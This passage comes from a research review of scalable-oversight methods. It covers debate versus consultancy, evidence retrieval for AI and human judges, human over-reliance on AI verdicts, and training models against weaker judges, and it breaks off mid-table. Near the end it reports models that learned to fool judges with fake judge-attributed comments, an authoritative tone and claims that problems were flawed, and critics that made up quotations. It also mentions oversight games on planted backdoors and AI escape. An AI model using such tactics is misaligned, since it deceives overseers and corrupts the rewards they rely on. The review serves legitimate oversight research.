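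GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments. The arguments seem to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Human judges may have read the transcripts in a similar way, since 81% of those who answered a survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### How much of debate's success was delivery of evidence?

If debate works mainly by giving judges evidence, they should do at least as well when they can read the source directly. Kenton and colleagues tested this with stories, Wikipedia articles and experts' explanations of science answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

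Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. For most judges, debate came second, ahead of consultancy and answering without the article. The exception was Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, which did no better after a debate between two stronger models than without any help.

Other results also suggest that the passages mattered more than the exchange of arguments. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one-round and three-round debates. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 got much worse after the second. If accuracy had depended mostly on rebuttals, cutting them should have lowered it.

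Debate's advantage over answering alone also shrank when Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge. On questions about mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little as a judge, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro's own reasoning caused 11 of the errors in 12 logic problems it judged wrongly after a debate, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

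Delivery can't be the whole explanation, because consultants could use the same quotation tool and had the same total number of words, yet GPT-4-Turbo reached only 54% with their help. Quoting from both sides evidently made a large difference. Debate's early success probably came mostly from this two-sided selection of passages and less from the arguments.

Neither study replaced the opponents with an ordinary search program that picks the passages closest to the question and the two answers, up to the same word limit. This would be a useful test, because if the judge did just as well, the opponents would be unnecessary. Testing a judge that reads the full article is not a substitute, because an overseer that needs help choosing evidence usually has far more than one article to read.

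### When the expert chooses which answer to defend

Assigning a consultant the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it would in ordinary use, since a good model is usually right. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway. On the hidden-text tasks, that answer was correct 88% of the time.

Judges in this version of consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. This made them highly accurate, and on the hidden-text tasks they were more accurate than judges who also heard an opponent. But a judge that always agreed would score 88% on these questions while accepting every wrong answer the consultant gave, much like the imaginary OpenTrust protocol.

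Adding an opponent made judges much better at catching wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting correct ones. A lone consultant might be the better choice for a developer who wants the highest average accuracy from a model that is usually right. The opponent is worth some lost accuracy when the overseer's main job is to limit false acceptances.

### Debate with everything in view

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that changes one grid into another. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. In debate, another copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution, while consultancy had no critic.

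The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro F1 for identifying correct and incorrect solutions, compared with consultancy. It also shows, based on a review of the transcripts, how often the judge worked something out for itself when it gave a correct verdict.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
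| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, although a simpler prompt cut the gain for Qwen3.5-35B to 7.3 points. In these pairings, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. The changes in the other two pairings were too small to distinguish from chance.

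Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. They took its objection on trust, much as some judges deferred to a false note from an expert.

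The experiment included only five pairings, so these conditions are a plausible hypothesis, not an established rule. Both held in every successful pairing and neither held in any unsuccessful one, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairings also involved the most capable models, which may have had other advantages.

Although nothing was hidden from the judge, the critic could supply something close to evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail or a square in the grid that breaks the proposed rule. The judge could have found these alone, but checking a particular input is much easier than searching for one. This is also why the critic's ability seems to limit the judge's performance. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's.

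Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Rebuttals may help more in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra one partly made up for a weaker judge. For a single verdict, though, the simplest useful arrangement may be one answer, one independent critique and one judge that checks the critique.

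### People and models after the same debates

Carro and colleagues tested whether arguments alone can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no hidden text and no tool for verifying quotations. Each judge chose between the two statements before and after the debate.

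People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started about 10 points lower, so comparing the gains probably overstates debate's advantage. The final scores differ by about 9 points. People were still wrong in about two cases in five after a debate, too often for their judgments to be reliable.

The model judges had mixed results:

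| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, which suggests that two strong debaters may not make up for a very weak judge.

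Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their judgments but does not help weaker models do so. Part of this difference arises because most of the models were already accurate before the debate and had little room to improve. In another test, the researchers told each model to hold a true or false belief about the general topic, which put its accuracy before the debate at about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, while the accuracy of three other models barely changed.

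Some models can therefore benefit too. It is hard to know how closely this resembles a person changing their mind, because a model that keeps a false belief after a debate may just be following its instructions.

The human judges' improvement is evidence that debate can do more than supply passages from a source. The judges could not verify any fact the debaters stated, so they must have responded to how well each side explained its position or answered the other. But without verified evidence, a debater that invented facts convincingly would have had a good chance of winning.

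### Letting the experts settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two stronger models that disagree change their answers instead of making them argue to the end. The models look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

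The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two experts had given different answers, one of them correct. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Their average accuracy was as follows:

| Help for the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts arguing independently | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

The debate score is about what a judge would get by choosing between the two experts' answers at random. Disagreement Resolution did much better, beating debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. With one pair of experts, it raised the weakest judges' scores by an average of 6.3 points over debate but lowered stronger judges' scores by about 3 to 4 points.

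But the weak judges may have benefited because they had so little left to judge. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607, so it would also accept nearly every wrong answer they agreed on. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly more than Disagreement Resolution, although an overseer might not know which expert was better.

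Jiang and colleagues assume that both experts honestly try to find the answer. Their method is therefore a sensible way to combine advice from two trustworthy experts, but a poor check on a candidate model that might mislead the judge or persuade the other expert. When the experts agree too easily, the judge also loses the contrary evidence that debate is supposed to bring out.

### When each arrangement should work best

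A judge should choose its own evidence when the relevant source is short or easy to find. Kenton and colleagues' results support this even for weak judges, as long as the article fits in the prompt. Choosing its own evidence also prevents the judged model from deciding what the judge reads. This approach works less well when the judge doesn't know the right search terms, or when the answer depends on one line in thousands of pages.

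Letting the judged model alone choose the evidence can save the judge a long search when the model can identify the exact source of its answer, but the judge needs some control over what the model can leave out.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the candidate supply the details while the overseer decides which ones to check. If the overseer checks at random, it is much more likely to catch widespread errors than a single one. Suppose an answer has 100 citations. If 20 are false, checking 13 gives at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only one is false, the overseer must check 95 for the same chance.

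An opponent that knows which citation is false can point the judge to it. Two opponents should therefore help most when there is too much evidence for the judge to search, but a single passage or test would settle the question and the judge can verify it. They are less useful when the judge can't follow the decisive argument, or when both opponents lack the same knowledge. Most of these experiments used two copies of one model, which may well have the same gaps.

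If the judge also searches, it can find some of the evidence the opponent misses. Suppose a candidate gives a wrong answer and a page exists that disproves it. The judge finds the page 40% of the time, and an opponent finds it 80% of the time. If their failures are independent, at least one finds it in 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 88% of cases. If the judge always finds it when the opponent doesn't, the figure is 100%, and if the judge finds it only when the opponent does too, it stays at 80%. A judge that uses the debaters' words as its search terms will probably be closer to 80%.

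### Judges with both debate and search

Several fact-checking systems already combine debate and search. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two debaters the same evidence about a claim and has a third model moderate. This setup is meant to prevent errors like one in an earlier system, which rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas because it relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although it had also retrieved newer evidence for 52%. An opponent could have pointed out the newer figure.

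He and colleagues report that their system was 3.0% more accurate than existing methods with evidence chosen by human fact-checkers, and 1.8% more accurate with evidence from an automatic search. On 500 test claims, that is at most about 15 and 9 extra correct verdicts. Some of the gain may come from training the moderator on artificial debates, which they did because it had struggled with complex claims and sometimes went along with the debaters.

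Other systems use debate to decide what to search for. In *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (2025), one model argues that the retrieved documents are sufficient, while another argues that they aren't and proposes better queries. This is promising for a judge that stops searching too early, since the challenger has a reason to find what is missing. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), the debaters use different retrieval tools and search again in each round. If they still disagree at the end, a judge reads the debate along with scores for how faithful each debater was to its evidence.

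Debaters can also give the judge links to their sources, as in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Those debaters are instructed to favor sources that strongly support their side, so the judge should expect selective links. A judge that opens the links can see context the debaters left out, but it will see only documents that one of them chose unless it also runs its own searches.

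*MAD-Fact* (2025) comes closer to measuring what debate and search each contribute. Its evaluators can search for evidence and discuss a long answer over several rounds, and removing either ability made the system less accurate. But the tested evaluators were all based on GPT-4o-mini and assessed the answer as a group, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weak judge would decide between two stronger opponents.

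A direct test would give the same weak judge its own search tool, a debate between stronger models, both, or neither, with the same reading limit in every condition. It would need questions whose evidence is too long for the judge to read in full, and it would need to report false acceptances separately from accuracy. It should also include cases in which both debaters miss the decisive page, because the judge's own search could make the most difference there.

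## Do human overseers judge better with search results?

People judge factual claims more accurately when they can read relevant passages, and passages mislead them less than an AI model's verdict does. But passages take time to read, and the benefit may disappear once people have practised. People who research a question after seeing a model's answer may also trust that answer more, even when it is wrong.

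The experiments differ in who or what chose the evidence. In some, a search program or an AI assistant chose it. In others, a model arguing for one side chose it, or people searched for it themselves.

### Showing the evidence beside the answer

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that showed human judges the evidence behind a reply. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, could write a Google search query, take a passage of up to 500 characters from a result and use it to write a reply. Judges saw the passage next to the reply and said whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. They then picked the best of several replies.

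When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, human judges found it plausible and supported 78% of the time. Seeing the passage, they could notice replies that contradicted it or went beyond it, but they couldn't tell from it whether the passage was true or whether Sparrow had passed over a better page. Glaese and colleagues saw signs that the passages could be unreliable. Sparrow often found convincing results for medical and financial answers that broke its rules, and even for stereotypes, and the search did not exclude forums.

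The researchers separately rated 100 conversations for correctness themselves and judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The two percentages are close but measure different things in different conversations. Neither shows whether the evidence made human judges more accurate, because nobody rated the same answers without it.

### Passages or an explanation

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, made that comparison with 80 crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups. Each person checked 20 claims from a set of 200, half of them false. The claims were based on Wikipedia and written to be hard to verify.

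The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search program. The third saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same ten paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

People were right 59% of the time with only the claim, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Passages took 2.5 minutes per claim and explanations took 1.0, so the explanation seems the better choice. But the results look different when split by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right:

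| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. This is over-reliance, which means trusting an AI's help when you shouldn't. Adding the passages did not fix it, although people who saw both probably read the passages, since they spent 2.7 minutes per claim. The gap between 43% and 54% could be due to chance, because each group had only 16 people.

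Even 54% is barely better than chance. Passages kept people from being misled, but didn't reliably lead them to the right answer on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Those claims were probably harder. Also, for 18.5% of all claims, the ten paragraphs lacked at least one sentence needed for the verdict, and people judged these claims less accurately. One person looked for evidence of eleven Bee Gees tours, found mention of only a couple, and still judged the false claim to be true.

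GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so someone who always copied them would have been more accurate than the average person given either passages or an explanation. But they would also have accepted all of the model's errors. People's confidence was little help in finding their mistakes. They were more confident with passages than with explanations alone, whether they were right or wrong.

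### Which parts of an AI's check help people

The passages in that experiment came from a simple search program. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead had an AI assistant do the searching and showed people different parts of its work. They used 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's chatbot in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The human judges were online workers without special training who could search the web themselves in every condition, so the experiment measured what the assistant's search added to their own.

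The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched for evidence for and against each one, copied the most relevant quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. There were ten groups of about 72 people each. One group saw none of this, and the other nine saw different combinations of the search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. One of the nine saw two complete checks that reached opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate.

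The main comparison covers the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least sure. Its own verdicts were right on 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
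| Two opposing checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy. No other combination was significantly better overall than no help.

Selected quotes were the only help that raised people's accuracy when the assistant was right without lowering it when the assistant was wrong. Unselected search results made no clear difference, perhaps because people could already search or because they ignored the long lists. The assistant evidently chose useful quotes even for sentences on which its verdicts were poor. People who see only quotes have to draw their own conclusions, so a mistake in the assistant's reasoning doesn't pass directly into their verdicts.

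Verdicts caused over-reliance whether they came with reasoning and quotes or just a confidence score. AI judges similarly deferred to a supposed expert's note. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the human errors, because over-reliance persisted when Jain and colleagues offered to double people's pay for reaching 80% accuracy.

The benefit of quotes is less certain than the harm from verdicts. If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. In a later round, people from the same pool, who by then had more practice, scored 74.1% on these sentences without help, and quotes made no significant difference. Seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

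### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Badshah and colleagues marked their AI judges' undecided cases for human review but didn't test how well people would handle them. Jain and colleagues tested this. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of outputs that agreed with the majority as a confidence score. If the score was above 0.62, they kept the assistant's verdict. Otherwise, they replaced it with the majority verdict of several people.

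Let *q* be the share of cases that go to people, *h* their accuracy on those cases and *a* the assistant's accuracy on the same cases. The gain over using the assistant alone is then

gain = *q*(*h* − *a*)

Here *q* was 280/1,918, or 14.6%, *h* was 71.3% and *a* was 60.5%, so accuracy over all the sentences rose by 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. People were less accurate than the assistant overall, at 80.6% by majority vote, but they only needed to do better on the cases they received. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

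When people could see the selected quotes, their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. But this round allowed repeat participants, and no group worked without help at the same time. In the later round with practised people, the combined accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotes. Fewer people rated each sentence in that round, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but practice could explain much of the apparent benefit of the quotes.

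In a May 2026 follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found far smaller gains on a wider range of tasks. They collected 1,886 questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, and recruited more than 420 people without special expertise. On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9%. Combining the model's and people's answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy.

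People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was also a poor predictor of which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model was unsure, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

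The researchers interpret the difference as over-reliance. The evidence for this is weaker than in the two fact-checking studies, where wrong verdicts made people do worse than they did without help. In this experiment people did no worse than without help, and a model's suggestions are less useful anyway when its preferred answer is wrong. But people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second even when the second was correct, which supports the researchers' interpretation. People were given answers and explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how search results would have affected their judgments.

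### When people do their own research

If over-reliance comes from reading a model's account of the evidence, people might avoid it by finding the evidence themselves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 British freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first estimated the probability that each answer was correct, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". After updating their probabilities, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, then gave a final judgment. Half of them also saw GPT-4's list of things to look into when checking its answer.

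After this work, people were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by always agreeing with it. Their confidence in its answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong. Many treated the absence of contrary evidence as support, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

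Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some of the increase is reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing against the answer, the probability that it is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%

A careful person would therefore also grow more confident in most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate this from bias, because no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer. People moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the research or their own knowledge helped them somewhat to doubt the wrong ones.

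GPT-4's lists of things to look into were not very useful. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the listed items would help a layperson find the right answer. If a model has misunderstood a question, its suggestions for checking the answer may also be poor.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same work, also describes an experiment in which 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about similar topics without searching the web. These people were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. People who first read arguments for both answers did better on questions where the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

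These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants chatted with a model and then outperformed both the model and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found that, on general-knowledge questions, participants who asked the model less were right more often. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, which could explain part of the pattern. But participants may also have answered what they knew and copied the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

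### An adviser that cites its sources

Citations don't prevent over-reliance on an adviser that argues for only one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged claims about the disease. They did so in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o and 448 consultations with a single copy, which argued for the wrong verdict about half the time. All the advisers had reference sources and cited them.

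Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before, 60.0% after). But the study's more detailed results imply that consultancy raised accuracy from about 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and lowered it from about 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. These final scores are close to the 87% and 35% in the experiment with GPT-3.5's explanations.

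Among people with mainstream views, debate also reduced the share of sessions in which they abandoned a correct judgment, from 22.9% to 8.6%. No group saw the sources without the advisers, so we can't tell from this study whether the arguments helped more than the sources alone would have. Human judges in hidden-text debates relied mainly on quotations, but judges in Carro and colleagues' study improved without any verified evidence.

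### Time, independence and accuracy

An explanation saves time because the model has already read the evidence, but the person then depends on how well the model read it. At the speeds in Si and colleagues' experiment, checking a million claims would take about 17,000 hours with explanations and 42,000 with passages. Independent research, at 20 minutes per claim, would take about 333,000 hours.

The extra time doesn't guarantee better judgments. In Jain and colleagues' study, every kind of help made people slower, and unselected search results slowed them most but added little. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people spent and how often they were right. A short selection of good evidence seems worth the time, but someone has to select it.

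Showing people the model's verdict also makes their errors more like the model's. Their check is then less independent, and *h* moves towards *a* in the formula for the gain from combining them. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that having people commit to a judgment before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance. The freelancers did record a first guess, but before doing any research. A better test would have people research the question before seeing the model's answer.

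Selected quotes are a compromise between speed and independence, because people interpret the evidence themselves but read only what the model chose. The encouraging results for quotes came from an assistant trained to look for evidence on both sides of a claim. None of these studies tested people who saw only quotes that a candidate model had picked to defend its own answer.

When inexperienced people do routine fact-checking, the evidence therefore best supports showing them quotes found by an assistant independent of the model being judged, without showing them the assistant's verdict.

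### Which findings may not carry over

The models in these experiments are old. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often enough that people could sometimes catch a wrong verdict without any evidence. It once called a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that confirmed it. Current models contradict themselves less often, so people could find it harder to avoid over-relying on their explanations. Current models also search better, which could make the quotes they select more useful.

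The gain from sending uncertain cases to people is especially likely to change, because it depended on an assistant that was right on only 60.5% of those cases and whose confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. If a newer model were right on 75% of them, accuracy would fall if its verdicts were replaced with those of people, who were right 71.3% of the time. People would then have to judge more accurately, or the developer would have to find other cases on which people still do better than the model.

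The percentages for lay people may not apply to experts either. Many of the sentences in the Google DeepMind study made simple claims that a short quote can settle, such as that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. The legal and surgical questions were closer to overseeing a more capable model, and people often couldn't understand what they found when researching them. A lawyer or surgeon might have made much better use of the same 20 minutes, but no study here gave search results to experts in the subject. Experts might also rely less on a model's verdict, or more once it had been right many times about things they could check.

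## Does the advantage survive training against the judge?

Rewards based on retrieved evidence have made some models more accurate, but the judges in those experiments were larger than the models they trained. Google DeepMind researchers did train a model against a clearly weaker judge, but that judge had no search tool, and the model learned to fool it unless a critic took part. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that trains a stronger model against a weaker judge both with and without retrieval, so nobody knows yet whether the advantage survives.

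### Why a good judge can give bad rewards

Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a model's 1,000 answers are right, the judge passes 475 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so 9.5% of those it passes are wrong. If only a tenth are right, it passes 95 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 49% are wrong, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. A developer who tested the judge on the easier questions and then used it for training on the harder ones would reward wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

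Training then makes the 10% itself unreliable. Many of the runs described below use a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to one question and each answer's reward *r*ᵢ is compared with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose the model can't answer a question and writes eight wrong answers, of which the judge passes one. That answer gets an *A* of about +2.6 and the others get about −0.4, so the model can learn only which wrong answer the judge passes. If the judge passes each wrong answer independently 10% of the time, at least one of the eight passes in 57% of such groups. Over many such groups, the model learns to write more of the wrong answers that pass, and the false acceptance rate rises. Calibrated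 limits on a judge's errors fail under training for the same reason.

Picking the judge's favorite from many answers is a milder form of pressure than training against the judge, but it still makes some judges less accurate. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested various judges by having them choose among 32, 64 or 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. With EurusPRM-Stage2 as the judge, accuracy fell from 66% to 62% to 57.5% as the number of answers grew, because the judge had more chances to find one it overrated. With the paper's own judge, accuracy stayed at about 93%.

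### Judge hacking without evidence

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. The reward came from a judge that did not change during training and saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows six of the 12 combinations of model and judge, with accuracy measured on problems outside the training set.

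| Trained model | Judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

No combination gained more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang replaced the judge's reward with one for matching the correct answer, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points, so the judge had been limiting that model's gains. The 0.5B model gained little even with the new reward.

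The answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted the answer, though a calculator would have caught the error.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that, soon overtook the judge and peaked at 72.6%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising.

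The model had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Adding a critic, played by the same model and rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stable accuracy probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

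The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the team limited it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words, the critic routinely made up quotations. A program that checks quotations against the solution, like the one Khan and colleagues used for stories, should block made-up quotations.

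A critic that didn't train alongside the model helped no more than having no critic. Search may have the same weakness, since a search engine doesn't adapt to the model either. But documents may hold up better than a fixed critic because the model can't add a paper to a publication list by arguing that it belongs there.

### Does the judge's ability matter, or the gap?

A weak judge could be easy to hack because it makes many mistakes, or because the model it trains is so much more capable. The cause matters to a developer who keeps the same judge while the models improve. If only the judge's ability matters, the judge should stay about as hard to hack as before.

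Wang tried to separate the judge's ability from its advantage over the trained model. Wang measured ability by AUC, the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and advantage by the difference between the judge's AUC and the model's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale. The extent of hacking late in training correlated at −0.69 with ability and −0.30 with advantage, and only the first correlation was clearly different from zero. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

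This favors the judge's own ability as the explanation, but Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two formally. They also provide little evidence about weak overseers, because only one combination used a judge smaller than the trained model. That 0.6B judge solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with 61% for the 1.5B model it judged. The model's accuracy fell to 46.5%, with no sign that the gap made hacking faster. All the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so a judge that works through the problem might behave differently.

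In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a game between a Guard and a stronger model called Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and estimated how these ratings change with general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences. From these estimates, they predicted how often oversight succeeds when the stronger model is 400 Arena points ahead, a gap at which people would prefer its answers about ten times out of eleven.

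| Game | What the Guard must do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden villain in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberately planted faults in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These figures already account for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The predicted success rates fall further as the capability gap grows.

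The results also varied between games. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often, mainly because more of their planted faults worked, not because the faults were better hidden. In the debate game, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no better at beating the judge. That fits Wang's result, though Engels and colleagues expected it because the game is a contest between two opponents. The models in these games were only prompted, not trained against their overseers, so the success rates could overstate how well oversight would work against a model that had been.

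### Putting retrieved evidence into the reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used web pages to compute a training reward. Before training, they searched Google using an existing answer to each prompt, saved up to ten pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked eight passages from the saved pages to match each new answer, and Qwen3-32B checked the whole answer against them. The reward was 0 if anything in the answer contradicted the passages and 1 otherwise.

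They compared this reward with two others. For one, a judge without evidence rated the answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. The other used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and counts how many the evidence supports. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is from AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers to general prompts.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
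|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Overall quality, no evidence | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
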